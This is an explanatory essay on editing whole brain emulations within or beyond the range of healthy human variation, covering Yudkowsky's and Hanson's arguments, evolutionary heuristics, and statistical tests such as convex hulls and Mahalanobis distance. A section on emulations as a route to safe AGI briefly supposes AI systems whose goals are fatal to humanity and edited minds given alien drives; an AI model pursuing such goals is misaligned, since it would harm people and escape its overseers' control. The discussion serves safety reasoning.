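# Changing an emulated brain within the range of human variation, and beyond it

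## The proposal to stay within the human range

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human being, but philosophers and researchers have argued for years about what people could safely do with one, because it would be software that its owners could edit. They might give it a better memory or a longer attention span, but they might also break it, or leave it clever and coherent but with aims the original person never had.

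One proposal for improving an emulated brain without damaging it is to keep every changed quantity within the range found in healthy people, for example by matching the traits of exceptional thinkers, and to treat anything beyond that range as untested. There is no human emulation to experiment on, so evidence about this proposal has to come from ordinary births, model neurons, the brains of people who score highly on tests, dopamine drugs, embryo editing, and the breeding of livestock and crops.

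### What an emulation contains

There is no official list of the parts an emulation needs. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that one needs at least a wiring diagram of the connections between neurons, a model of the activity that runs through them, some account of other cell types and of modulating systems such as hormones, and plasticity, the changes that activity makes to the wiring. A chatbot that imitates someone's way of talking does not qualify, however good the imitation, because its architecture is not the brain's.

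A parameter is any adjustable quantity in the emulation, and parameters exist at several levels. The lowest-level parameters describe parts of a cell, such as the density of an ion channel, a protein pore that lets charged atoms cross the cell membrane. Parameters at the next level describe whole cells and their connections, such as how fast a neuron recovers after firing or how strong a synapse is. Higher-level parameters describe many cells together, such as the size of a brain region or the amount of a chemical messenger like serotonin. The highest-level parameters are traits of the whole person, such as IQ or reluctance to harm others.

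An engineer could not set a whole-person trait such as IQ directly, but would have to translate "raise IQ to 140" into lower-level changes, and many different sets of changes might produce the same score. An edit can therefore be inside the human range at one level and outside it at another. For example, an emulation with an unremarkable IQ could have channel densities that no human neuron has. There would also be very many values to set. Schons estimates that a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters and that a detailed one often has millions. Even at 100 parameters per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 8.6 trillion.

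The code an editor would have to work with depends on how the emulation was built. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) contrasts two routes. Builders could measure how each neuron responds to its inputs and record the wiring, which would produce an enormous table of numbered neurons with their response profiles and connections. Or they could first work out what the brain's learning algorithms do, then write code with readable names such as "value function" and load in the scanned person's knowledge and desires as data. An editor of the table could compare each entry with human measurements but would have little idea which entries make a person cleverer. An editor of the readable code would find obvious things to adjust, but nobody has measured the range of a value function in healthy people.

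Both routes remain far off. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the work into recording neural activity, mapping the wiring and building computational models, and all three are most advanced in small animals. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley ran a model with the wiring of all 140,000 or so neurons in a fruit fly's brain. It reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming, with most of the virtual brain kept silent to avoid interference. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body that walks and grooms, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model has no plasticity and cannot form a memory. The closest attempt at a human model was at Fudan University in 2024, where researchers simulated 86 billion neurons for about five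 minutes of biological time at 1/120th of normal speed. Schons notes that they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan a million times coarser than a cell, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. According to IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026), a digital twin of one person's brain would have to keep the original's ability to learn and adapt. No current model does. Stanford has begun a human-brain project that will collect data over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that it is feasible. Schons expects the first human emulation within decades rather than years.

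### The range rule and its two claims

The proposal to stay within the human range, or the range rule, holds that a change is safe if it keeps every parameter inside the healthy range, and unvalidated if it takes any parameter outside it. "Unvalidated" means that no living person supplies evidence about the change, not that the change is harmful.

A single edit within the human range that drove an emulation mad, or gave it new aims, would refute the claim that such edits are safe. An edit outside the range that worked well would not refute the claim that nobody had evidence of its safety beforehand. It would only show that the limit had ruled out a beneficial change.

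Defining a healthy range also requires a reference sample, which means choosing whose standard of health to use and where and when to measure. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, point out that the levels people call natural are partly products of modern life. Better nutrition, hygiene and medicine have raised height, longevity and IQ. Serotonin levels vary with diet and time of day. Engineers who took their ranges from different countries or decades might therefore get different limits.

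The range rule combines ideas from several writers, none of whom states the whole rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about leaving the range. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg devised a test for proposed enhancements, Nicholas Agar distinguished modest from extreme improvement, and Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argued for change within normal variation. None of the four positions includes the claim that a change is safe because it falls inside the range.

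### Yudkowsky's box and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2009 that human brains are very hard to upgrade. He used Williams syndrome to challenge the idea that, because the frontal cortex grew relative to the rest of the brain as humans evolved from apes, enlarging it further might improve the brain again. People with the syndrome, which results from a deletion on chromosome 7, are extremely sociable, show little fear of strangers as children, and talk fluently but struggle with arithmetic and shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributed part of this pattern to the proportions of the cortex. The frontal part is its normal size but the back is smaller than usual, so frontal signals dominate more often than they should.

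Deacon's explanation is open to doubt. The children's fluency could come from practice rather than an imbalance of signals, since talking is what they can do, and close linguistic study finds characteristic grammatical errors beneath the fluency. But Yudkowsky's general argument does not depend on this example. Evolution tests each part of a brain only alongside the other parts as they happen to be. This makes the part robust under those conditions, and any robustness beyond them is luck. Each part therefore relies on its neighbours behaving as usual, and a person who starts enlarging or strengthening parts has left what Yudkowsky called the "ancestral box of parameter ranges". He thought that things often simply break outside those ranges.

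He expected the damage to accumulate. A first change might succeed, but the second would start from a brain already outside the human range, and by the fifth or sixth the brain might not tolerate any more. He warned that some failures could stay hidden for a while. He thought improvement was possible for a sufficiently capable designer, who could alter one thing while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those.

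Yudkowsky offered psychosis as a sign of how narrow the box is, since a chemical imbalance too subtle for years of brain imaging to pin down can produce full-blown madness. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because psychosis occurs in people whose brains nobody has edited. It shows that brains are fragile, but not that they fail at the edge of the healthy range. One reader of the essay objected more broadly that living systems tend to tolerate changes in the concentrations of their active compounds. That tolerance would make disaster less likely, but the reader noted that it would also counteract deliberate improvements.

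The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that some changes far outside the human range ought to work. He thought it pretty obvious that a brain would still function if every part ran faster by the same factor. He also thought that adding neurons in the same proportion everywhere was probably a good bet, and that one could then search among different relative sizes for the parts. He reasoned that evolution had faced limits on the speed and number of components it could use. If so, the absence of faster and larger brains is not evidence that they would fail.

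The case for speeding up an emulation is stronger than Hanson's short comment makes it. Moving the program to a faster computer changes no parameter in the model, and each neuron keeps its timing relative to every other. The outside world, however, would seem to slow down. Another commenter worried that, since the brain keeps time with neurons, a faster brain might learn badly from real events if it links events that fall within a certain interval. A simulated environment sped up by the same factor would remove the mismatch. The case for proportionate growth is weaker, because growth does alter the model and Hanson offered no example of a brain that had grown that way and worked. His proposal also shows that "outside the range" is ambiguous. A brain of double size would exceed the healthy range in every region but keep human proportions, which is the reverse of Williams syndrome as Deacon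 explained it.

### Why evolution has not already made the change

Hanson's point about evolution's limits explains why evolution might not have made a useful change already, a question that others had used to test proposed enhancements. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If an easy mutation made people much cleverer without drawbacks, it should have spread by now. He listed exceptions, including sets of changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another together, which evolution would need eons to assemble.

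Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, developed the idea into a heuristic. Of any proposed enhancement they ask why humans have not already evolved to be that way, and they accept three kinds of answer:

- Circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of body mass and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and a newborn's head must fit through the birth canal. Plentiful food and caesarean delivery have relaxed both constraints.
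- People want something that evolution did not select for. More compassion might have cost an individual some reproductive success and still be good for society.
- Evolution could not get there, because it lacked the materials or the time, or because every small step towards the goal made things worse.

Someone who can't give a plausible answer should suspect that the enhancement has a hidden drawback. A good answer removes only that reason for suspicion, and Bostrom and Sandberg say the enhancement may still fail or have unforeseen side effects.

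For emulations, the heuristic gives different results from the range rule. An emulation has no skull and needs no food, so the heuristic raises little objection to a larger brain, even though it may exceed the human range. Raising the level of a chemical messenger is more suspicious, even if many people already have the new level. Bodies can make more of such substances with few resources, so it is still unclear why evolution favored lower levels.

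Whether the heuristic covers changes within the human range depends on how enhancement is defined. In 2008 Bostrom and Sandberg defined it as an improvement beyond a subsystem's normal healthy state in some individual, which could include giving an average person an excellent memory. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) uses "normal healthy range" instead, which excludes that change. It is still worth asking why such a trait is not more common, because people with excellent memories show that evolution can produce the trait, but not that it has no drawbacks. The trait may also be rare for reasons other than a drawback. By the figures that Bostrom and colleagues give, a recessive mutation that raised fitness by 0.1 per cent would need 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. They add that useful combinations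 of gene variants may exist without having had time to spread.

### Moderate steps and normal variation

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Agar accepts some moderate enhancement and rejects all radical enhancement. As Brennan (2023) summarises the distinction in *Weak transhumanism*, moderate enhancements improve significant abilities to a level within or just beyond what is currently possible for human beings, and radical enhancements take them far beyond it. Agar would object to radical enhancement even if the enhanced mind worked perfectly. He fears that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant and so lose their connection to their past selves, that they might claim a higher moral status than everyone else, and that ordinary scientists would be unable to understand the conclusions of their science. Because he tolerates results "just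 beyond" present limits, his boundary is looser than the edge of the healthy range.

Brennan accepts Agar's worries and proposes a way to avoid them. A society could enhance itself moderately, wait until the new abilities had become normal, and repeat this over generations until people had abilities that would look radical today. To keep any one person from changing radically, each enhancement must be moderate compared with that person's own baseline, measured from the age of two or later, and some enhancements must happen before birth or in early childhood.

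The same move would make the range rule meaningless if its users let the reference sample drift. They could edit an emulation to the edge of the human range, count the result as a healthy mind, recompute the range and repeat. Every step would stay within the current range, but nothing would limit how far the series could go. The steps would be legitimate only if each new mind were added to the sample because it had passed testing, not merely because it had become familiar. Yudkowsky expects tolerance to run out after several changes, which is a direct reason to doubt that small steps add up safely. Brennan's argument concerns identity and values and does not address this.

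Limiting changes to the human range would give up a great deal if most of the worthwhile improvement lay outside it. Kahane and Savulescu give the best reason to think that it does not. They separate "normal range" enhancement from "supranormal" enhancement and complain that debate has fixed on the second. They argue that change within the range is desirable because evolution and chance set people's present levels of serotonin, intelligence or altruism, and neither process was directed at what people value. People also differ widely, so even if some level were ideal, most would not have it. Giving most people an IQ of 140 or a lifespan of 110 would change the world while staying inside the present range. One objection is that brains are complex and any change will have side effects. Kahane and Savulescu reply that people's existing levels also have good and bad effects, and that one must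 weigh them all. That is fair, but it requires evidence about each intervention and gives no general assurance of safety.

Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, also wants to learn from existing people, whom he treats as billions of natural experiments in what makes a capable brain. But his goal is to create people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability. On a normally distributed trait, about 2.3 per cent of people lie more than two standard deviations above the average and about one in a trillion lie more than seven, so there is almost certainly no living example. People already carry the gene variants he would combine, but a person with that combination would be outside the human range. He stops at seven because changing the process that creates humans carries many risks and he sees no need to go further. This limit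 reflects his judgement about how much risk is worth taking and is not based on a measurement.

### Emulations as a safe route to advanced AI

The range rule matters most to people who hope that emulations could make advanced AI safer. Salamon presents that hope in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities comparable to those of human researchers. Salamon worries that most of the goals such a system might have would be fatal to humanity, and that designing one with the right goals is difficult. Emulations are a "relatively known quantity" by comparison, because they copy people and so have human values. A project that reached emulation first could run its researchers a hundred or a thousand times faster, turning a four-year lead over rivals into as much as four thousand years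 of working time to design safety measures. Operators could also restart the same emulated person repeatedly to see how that person behaves in a given role.

People can trust an emulation without inspecting its values or understanding its code if it faithfully copies someone whose character they already know. Editing the emulation immediately weakens that guarantee, and Salamon mentions cognitive enhancement only with the caution that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". For safety, Byrnes would like an opaque file that runs one smart, kind adult and breaks if anyone alters it, but he does not believe anyone can build one. He thinks emulation will require understanding how the brain works, and people with that understanding could try giving the cortex ten times as many neurons, or replacing a person's innate drives with a drive to maximise a share price.

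An unmodified copy may be less trustworthy than Salamon hopes. Benson-Tilsen considers the danger of altered values much higher for emulation than for other ways of raising human intelligence. The structures beneath the cortex, which have most to do with values, are more varied in their physiology and so harder to model. Builders would fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever seemed to work. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation could help align AI with human values, but has become less certain of this as AI has advanced rapidly.

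An edited emulation is no longer a copy of a known person, but if it stays within the human range, it is supposedly still a person of a kind that could have existed. This gives only limited assurance about its motives. Kahane and Savulescu put the share of psychopaths in the population at 1 per cent, and many people who are healthy by any medical standard are selfish or cruel. An edit could make a kind emulation unkind while keeping every parameter within the human range. If the purpose is to preserve one person's motives, the range for the species is too wide, and the edited emulation has to be compared with that person.

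### Combinations that nobody has had

Suppose an engineer gives an emulation the serotonin level of one healthy person, the frontal cortex size of a second and the synaptic strengths of a third. Each value occurs in a living person, but no one has ever had all three together, so the set is an unseen combination. The edit is within the human range under a single-parameter test, which checks each parameter separately against its own healthy range. It may still be outside under a joint test, which checks whether the whole set resembles the sets that occur in real people.

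The sickle-cell gene variant is a simple case in which the single-parameter test gives the wrong answer. A person who inherits one copy gains resistance to malaria. Healthy carriers may have inherited it from either parent, so each copy passes the test when considered alone, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia, which can be fatal. Something similar can happen with drugs that act on the brain. Kahane and Savulescu discuss an experiment in which citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin, made people less willing to endorse harming one person to save several others. The drug had this effect on participants with high empathic concern but not on those with low concern. The effect of a given change in serotonin on moral judgement therefore seems to depend on a person's other traits.

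Yudkowsky's argument favours the joint test, although his image of a box suggests a list of separate ranges. If each part has been shown to work only alongside the others as they were, then evolution has tested combinations, and a value copied from one brain to another is separated from the values it was tested with. Bostrom and Sandberg note, however, that some beneficial traits require several mutations at once, which may never have occurred together among a finite number of ancestors. A combination can therefore be missing from the human record even if nothing is wrong with it. Whether an unseen combination falls inside the human range depends on which test one applies, and none of the writers behind the range rule chose between them.

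## Ordinary births as combinations never seen before

Children inherit gene variants that have each worked in somebody before, but apart from identical twins, no two people have had the same set. The brain that grows from each new set has cell counts, connection strengths and receptor levels that have never occurred together, yet most of these children are healthy. If a new combination were enough to put a mind outside the human range, almost everybody would have started life outside it, and the range rule would not help identify risky changes.

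A usable definition of "inside" must therefore include most healthy babies once they have grown up, since a newborn's brain differs from every adult's. It must also exclude some brains, or it would be no use to an engineer. Statistics and machine learning commonly use three definitions: a separate limit on each parameter, a distance from the average that allows for correlation, and the convex hull.

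### Limits on each parameter

The single-parameter test defines a box around the parameter values of healthy people. Each parameter j has a lower limit aⱼ and an upper limit bⱼ, and a set of values x is inside the box if aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every j.

How many people pass depends on where the limits are. If they enclose the middle 95 per cent of healthy people, as the normal range for a blood test usually does, a healthy person has a 95 per cent chance of passing on any one parameter. With 100 independent parameters, the chance of passing on all of them is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent, so this box excludes nearly everyone.

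An engineer could instead set the limits at the most extreme values ever measured in a healthy person. A new member of the population would then have a 2/(N + 1) chance of breaking the high or low record on a given parameter, where N is the number of people in the sample. If the sample were everyone alive, the chance would be about one in four billion. But by Schons's low estimate, an emulation would have 8.6 trillion parameters, so an ordinary newborn would grow up to break about 2,000 records. This calculation assumes that engineers could match different people's neurons one to one, which they cannot. Still, it suggests that a box would work only for a short list of parameters, such as the sizes of brain regions or the average levels of chemical messengers.

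### A distance that allows for correlation

A box also leaves out correlations between parameters. Suppose the sizes of two neighbouring brain regions have a correlation of 0.8, and the healthy range for each is within 2 SD of the average. One person is at +2 SD on both, and another is at +2 SD on the first and −2 SD on the second. Both pass the box test, but people with a large first region usually have a large second one, so the second person is much more unusual.

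The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how strange:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the list of average values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each parameter varies and how closely each pair varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks distances in directions where people differ a lot and stretches them in directions where people hardly differ. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a point whose straight-line distance from two clouds of data is the same. Its Mahalanobis distance from the tighter cloud is more than three times its Mahalanobis distance from the other.

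For two traits measured in SD, with values a and b and correlation r, the formula becomes D² = (a² + b² − 2rab)/(1 − r²). With r = 0.8, D² is (4 + 4 − 6.4)/0.36, or 4.4, at (+2, +2) and (4 + 4 + 6.4)/0.36, or 40, at (+2, −2). If the traits are normally distributed, about 11 per cent of people are at least as far out as the first point, and about one in 485 million are at least as far out as the second. A box test would miss the second point, which has the kind of disproportion that Deacon blamed for Williams syndrome.

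More traits make the distance harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer wants an emulation at +2 SD on ten independent traits. About one person in 44 exceeds that level on any one trait, so the chance of exceeding it on all ten is about 4 in 10¹⁷, or one in about 27 quadrillion births. Yet the point at exactly +2 SD on all ten has a squared distance of only 10 × 4 = 40. With ten traits, small deviations add up, so the squared distance averages 10 across people. About one person in 59,000 reaches 40 or more, which would be about 136,000 people alive today.

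The two figures differ because the distance leaves out direction. Those 136,000 people are spread across all directions from the average. Most have a mixture of high and low values, and the same squared distance of 40 could also belong to someone who is average on nine traits and 6.3 SD above average on the tenth. Hardly any of them resemble the person the engineer has in mind, who is high on everything. The engineer chooses a direction on purpose, usually because it is desirable, so the good health of people equally far from average in other directions is weak evidence about the design.

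### The convex hull and how quickly it empties

The convex hull contains every weighted average of the people in the sample. If their values are p₁ to p_N, a new set of values x is inside the hull when

x = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N

for some weights w that are all zero or more and add up to 1. With one trait the hull is just the range from the lowest person to the highest. With two or more it cuts off the empty corners of the box, so (+2, −2) is inside only if real people surround it on every side. The ten-trait design sits right at the edge of the hull of everyone alive, because only about one living person would have as high a total over the ten traits.

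Many researchers use the hull to separate interpolation, estimating within known examples, from extrapolation, estimating beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) adopts that definition to show how little it helps. It relies on a theorem about N points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As the paper states it, when d grows large, a new point from the same ball almost certainly falls inside the hull of those N points if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly falls outside if N is smaller.

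If each independent parameter is one dimension, the theorem limits how many parameters a sample can cover. Covering 78 parameters takes 7 billion people and covering 79 takes 9.8 billion, so the world's 8 billion people are enough for up to about 78. A sample of 100,000 people is enough for up to about 45. These figures are rough because the theorem is asymptotic, becoming exact only as the number of dimensions grows without limit, and because human traits are not uniformly distributed in a ball.

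The figures are also too generous. Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, proved a result about the whole sample. Below roughly 2^(d/2) points, probably none lies inside the hull of the rest, and above that number, at least one probably does. A new point can still be almost sure to land outside at that stage, just as a lottery can have a winner while any given ticket almost certainly loses. The new point's chance of landing inside equals the share of the ball's volume that the hull fills. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite a proof that filling most of a ball takes about d^(d/2) points. They also cite a figure of about 2.14^d for a cube, which corresponds to independent, uniformly distributed traits. For normally distributed traits, a calculation in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes*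 (2022) puts the threshold near e^(d/2).

| How the traits are distributed | People needed for d traits | Traits that 8 billion people cover | Traits that 100,000 people cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball, as Balestriero and colleagues state it | 2^(d/2)/d | about 78 | about 45 |
| Independent and normal | e^(d/2) | about 45 | about 23 |
| Independent and uniform | 2.14^d | about 30 | about 15 |
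| Uniform in a ball, for a single newcomer | d^(d/2) | about 16 | about 10 |

The normal case is probably the closest to human traits, and simulations suggest that even its figure is too high at small sizes. In a tutorial that reproduces the paper's experiments under the same title, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, seven normally distributed traits need about 250 points for an even chance of a new point landing inside, while the formula would give 33.

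Correlation between normally distributed traits does not make a new point more likely to fall inside the hull. Correlated traits are a stretched and tilted version of independent ones, and stretching or tilting moves no point across the hull's boundary. The number of dimensions falls only when some traits are exact linear functions of others. Simulations by Balestriero and colleagues agree. When their data lay in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, adding dimensions to the larger space made no difference. When the data lay along a single curve that wound through all the dimensions, the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions, although one number was enough to specify each point.

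They also tested real images. They turned each image into 512 numbers, either by random mixing or by running it through a neural network already trained to recognise images, and then picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The table gives the percentage of new images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Image collection (training images) | Random mixing: 10, 20, 30 numbers | Trained network: 10, 20, 30 numbers |
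|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (50,000) | 83, 12, 0 | 95, 52, 14 |
| CIFAR, small photographs (50,000) | 89, 41, 15 | 92, 21, 0 |
| ImageNet, photographs (1 million) | 81, 48, 22 | 90, 26, 1 |

When photographs were described by 30 of the trained network's 512 numbers, almost all new ones fell outside the hull, and using a million examples helped little. Yet image classifiers handle new photographs very well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will perform well. Similarly, nearly every baby, measured on a hundred traits, falls outside the hull of everyone alive, yet most are healthy.

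The hull also includes combinations that it should not. *Everything all at once* (2025), a statistical paper on exposure to several pesticides at once, treats the hull as the limit of interpolation but warns that regions inside it may contain little or no data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which the hull leaves out cases it should include. Suppose nearly all cases lie on the edge of a circle and a few lie inside it. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it covers the rare cases in the middle and misses almost all the common ones.

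The pesticide paper also describes a graded measure that could apply to edits. It is the distance from the edited values to the nearest point of the hull, divided by the total distance that the edit moved them. It is 0 if the edit stays inside the hull and rises towards 1 as more of the move lies outside. An emulation of somebody in the sample starts inside the hull, but with many parameters nearly every person is a corner of it, so most edits immediately move the values outside. Only edits that move the person towards other people in the sample, or blends of them, are sure to score 0. Even then, a score of 0 is a poor guarantee that the edited brain will work, since some model neurons fail at the average of settings that each work.

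### Why the babies are healthy

One explanation for the success of babies is that the hull is the wrong shape. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives the example of the world's mobile phones, whose positions in three dimensions lie on a curved two-dimensional surface, that of the Earth. A new phone can be outside the hull of the others and still be in an ordinary place, while the average position of two phones on opposite sides of the planet is near its centre. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies this idea to neural networks. A prediction can be an extrapolation by the hull test and still be an interpolation along the curved surface where the data lie, and the paper suggests that most successful predictions are both. Networks probably do badly on inputs that are off the surface.

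Human development would supply such a surface. The same genes and growth process influence many parts of the brain together, and the parts adjust to one another as they form. A child can therefore have a set of values that no one has had before, and those values can still work together. Nobody has mapped this surface for the human brain, so an engineer cannot check whether a proposed set of values lies on it.

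Almost everyone is a combination never seen before, and most people are fine. But the health of babies is evidence about combinations only in proportion to how often births produce them, so it doesn't show that an engineer could safely mix healthy values at will. With a correlation of 0.8, only about one person in 485 million is as far out as the point (+2, −2). If every person that far out were gravely ill, the health statistics for newborns would look no different.

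Births also have a filter that a designer lacks. Some embryos die before birth, so their combinations are never counted among births, and the parents survived to adulthood with a working set of genes. Even then, some combinations of harmless parts fail, as with the sickle-cell variant. An engineer who writes values from several people into an adult brain skips the inheritance, the growth and the filter.

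A birth also differs from an edit to an emulated brain because a baby has no earlier self to preserve. If a child grows up colder or more reckless than either parent, nothing has gone wrong with the process, because that is who the child is. Even a perfect record of healthy births would therefore support the claim that a new combination can make a sound mind, but not the claim that an edit preserves a particular one.

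So ordinary births refute the strictest version of the range rule, which requires that a combination has already occurred in somebody. They would also give some support to an engineer who simulated inheritance and growth from two real people and accepted the whole resulting set of values. But this would produce a new person, and the aim was to improve an existing one. If the engineer ran the simulation a million times and kept the cleverest result, the selection would again push the values in a direction that is rare among ordinary births. A rule for embryo editing that allows only common gene variants has the same weakness, since each variant may be common even if the chosen set is not.

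### Predicting a combination from its parts

Mixing healthy values freely would be safe if their effects simply added up. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) shows that if an outcome is a sum of separate contributions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on, one can calculate the outcome of an unseen combination from combinations already seen. With two changes, A and B, the result with both is the result with A alone, plus the result with B alone, minus the result with neither. But a child with two sickle-cell variants has sickle-cell disease, whereas this formula would predict a child twice as well protected from malaria and otherwise healthy.

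*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) uses the term "Cartesian-product extrapolation" for going from values seen separately to all their combinations. The paper proves that a model of additive effects can reproduce the correct outcome for combinations absent from its training data, but adds that the results may not always be reasonable. A model can therefore correctly predict what a combination would do even if the combination is a bad one.

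Drug research provides a test of additivity on living cells. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) trained models on the effects of single drugs and used them to predict the effects of drugs given together. Their first dataset covered 38 cancer drugs and 39 human cell lines, with 11,856 measurements of single drugs for training and 358,560 measurements of pairs for testing. Their own model, which allows drugs to interact, had an average squared error of 1.05, against 1.68 for a model that only adds effects. On the second dataset, with 101 drugs and over two million test measurements, the additive model had the lower error, 0.73 against 0.82.

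An error of 1 in these units means that a typical prediction missed by about the ordinary spread of the single-drug results, so neither model was precise. The reversal between the collections matters more for emulations. Data on single changes did not settle how much structure the model should have for representing interactions, and Šola and colleagues say that performance on new cases is a better way to judge this. Their mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about how the parts interact, including that a shared source of random variation always pushes the interacting part of the result in the same direction. Someone who had tested every parameter of an emulation separately and found each change harmless would be in a similar position to a researcher with only the single-drug data.

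Predictions far beyond the data need strong assumptions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives limits on extrapolation error for holomorphic functions, which are roughly those so smooth that their behaviour in one region fixes their behaviour elsewhere. Nobody has shown that a person's behaviour depends this smoothly on brain parameters, and Yudkowsky's example of psychosis suggests that some changes in those parameters alter behaviour abruptly.

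### Recent tests for unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning researchers face a practical version of the problem when a classifier must detect images of a different kind from those it was trained on, which they call out of distribution. One popular method calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the network's internal features of a new image to the average features of each known class, and rejects the image if all the distances are large.

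Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why this method works well for some networks and badly for others. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, one strong network wrongly accepted 58 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, while another, slightly less accurate at its ordinary task, accepted 31 per cent. The method assumes that features are normally distributed and that every class has the same covariance matrix. Neither assumption held in the worse network. Some images had much larger features than others, and the distance mostly tracked their overall size. Müller and Hein therefore rescale every set of features to the same length before measuring, so that only the direction counts. This consistently improved results across 44 networks, but on one difficult collection the best network still accepted 18 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

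Blank images of a single colour often wrongly passed the original test, because their small features put them close to the average. A perfectly average brain would pass for the same reason, with a distance of zero. But on 1,000 independent, normally distributed parameters, real people have squared distances of about 1,000, give or take 45, and nobody is near zero. A distance test for brains should therefore reject values that are too close to the average as well as those too far from it.

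Averaging over many parameters can also hide a dangerous change in one. Moving a single parameter from the average to +6 SD, a level that about one person in a billion exceeds, adds 36 to the squared distance. That is less than the ordinary variation of 45 between healthy people, so the edit would pass a distance test. A box test, which checks each parameter against its own range, would catch it. Engineers would need both tests, and even if an edit passed both, they might not have measured the right things.

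Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this last difficulty has no simple fix. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then gave it dogs. The Mahalanobis method scored 0.537 at flagging the dogs as unfamiliar, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The training task did not require the features that separate dogs from cats, so the network had not learned them. Using only the most relevant features raised scores by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images. The best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image also made detection worse for others. Similarly, the parameters that explain differences between healthy people may not be the ones that distinguish a healthy mind from a broken one, and an engineer with no broken emulations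 to study would not know which parameters to watch.

Density tests avoid the assumption of a single bell-shaped cloud. One version that Grasselli and colleagues review finds the known cases nearest to a new one and estimates how crowded that neighbourhood is:

density = (k − 1)/(M × V)

where k is the number of neighbours, M is the size of the sample and V is the volume that holds those neighbours. The calculation of V uses the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, so it can follow a curved surface where a hull cannot. In simulations of materials, low density goes with larger errors. The result depends on how one chooses to describe the cases, though, and Grasselli and colleagues point to "activity cliffs", pairs of molecules with nearly the same structure and very different properties. A brain could likewise be close to many healthy ones and behave unlike any of them. Density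 is probably the best of these tests for deciding which edits need the most caution, but it measures how familiar an edit is, and familiarity is only indirect evidence of safety.

### A parameter that no human has

All the combinations so far use parameters that vary between people. An engineer could also add something no human brain has, such as a receptor for an invented chemical messenger or a direct connection to a digital memory. This would in effect give the emulation a new parameter, one that is zero in every human who has ever lived.

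Ord calls a prediction about such a case hyperpolation. Interpolation stays within the convex hull, which is the set of weighted averages of the known examples. Extrapolation leaves the convex hull but stays within the affine hull, as a larger version of a familiar difference would. The affine hull also allows negative weights, so it extends without limit, but only in directions in which the examples already differ. Hyperpolation goes outside the affine hull. Strictly speaking, newborns fall outside it too, because 8 billion people can differ in at most 8 billion independent directions and an emulation may have trillions of parameters. But a newborn's new direction is a slightly different mixture of ordinary variation, whereas everyone so far has had zero invented receptors.

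For once the three tests agree, but only because there is no evidence about the new direction. The box has no width in that direction, the hull has no thickness, and the covariance matrix contains a variance of zero, so it has no inverse and any departure counts as infinitely far.

Ord shows that prediction is sometimes possible even here. The curve cos(√(x² + 400)) looks arbitrary, but it is a slice, 20 units off centre, through the circular ripple cos(√(x² + y²)). Anyone who guesses the ripple can predict heights well away from the slice, and the guess is attractive because the ripple is simpler than the slice. A reader in a forum discussion of *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* objected that the paper demonstrates this only for a handful of such cases, and that the only method that always works is the dull one of assuming that the new variable makes no difference. For an emulation,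 that would mean assuming that the invented receptor leaves the rest of the brain undisturbed, which is what an engineer would need to find out. Byrnes's readable code might give an engineer a theory of the brain simple enough to extend, but his table of numbered neurons alone would not.

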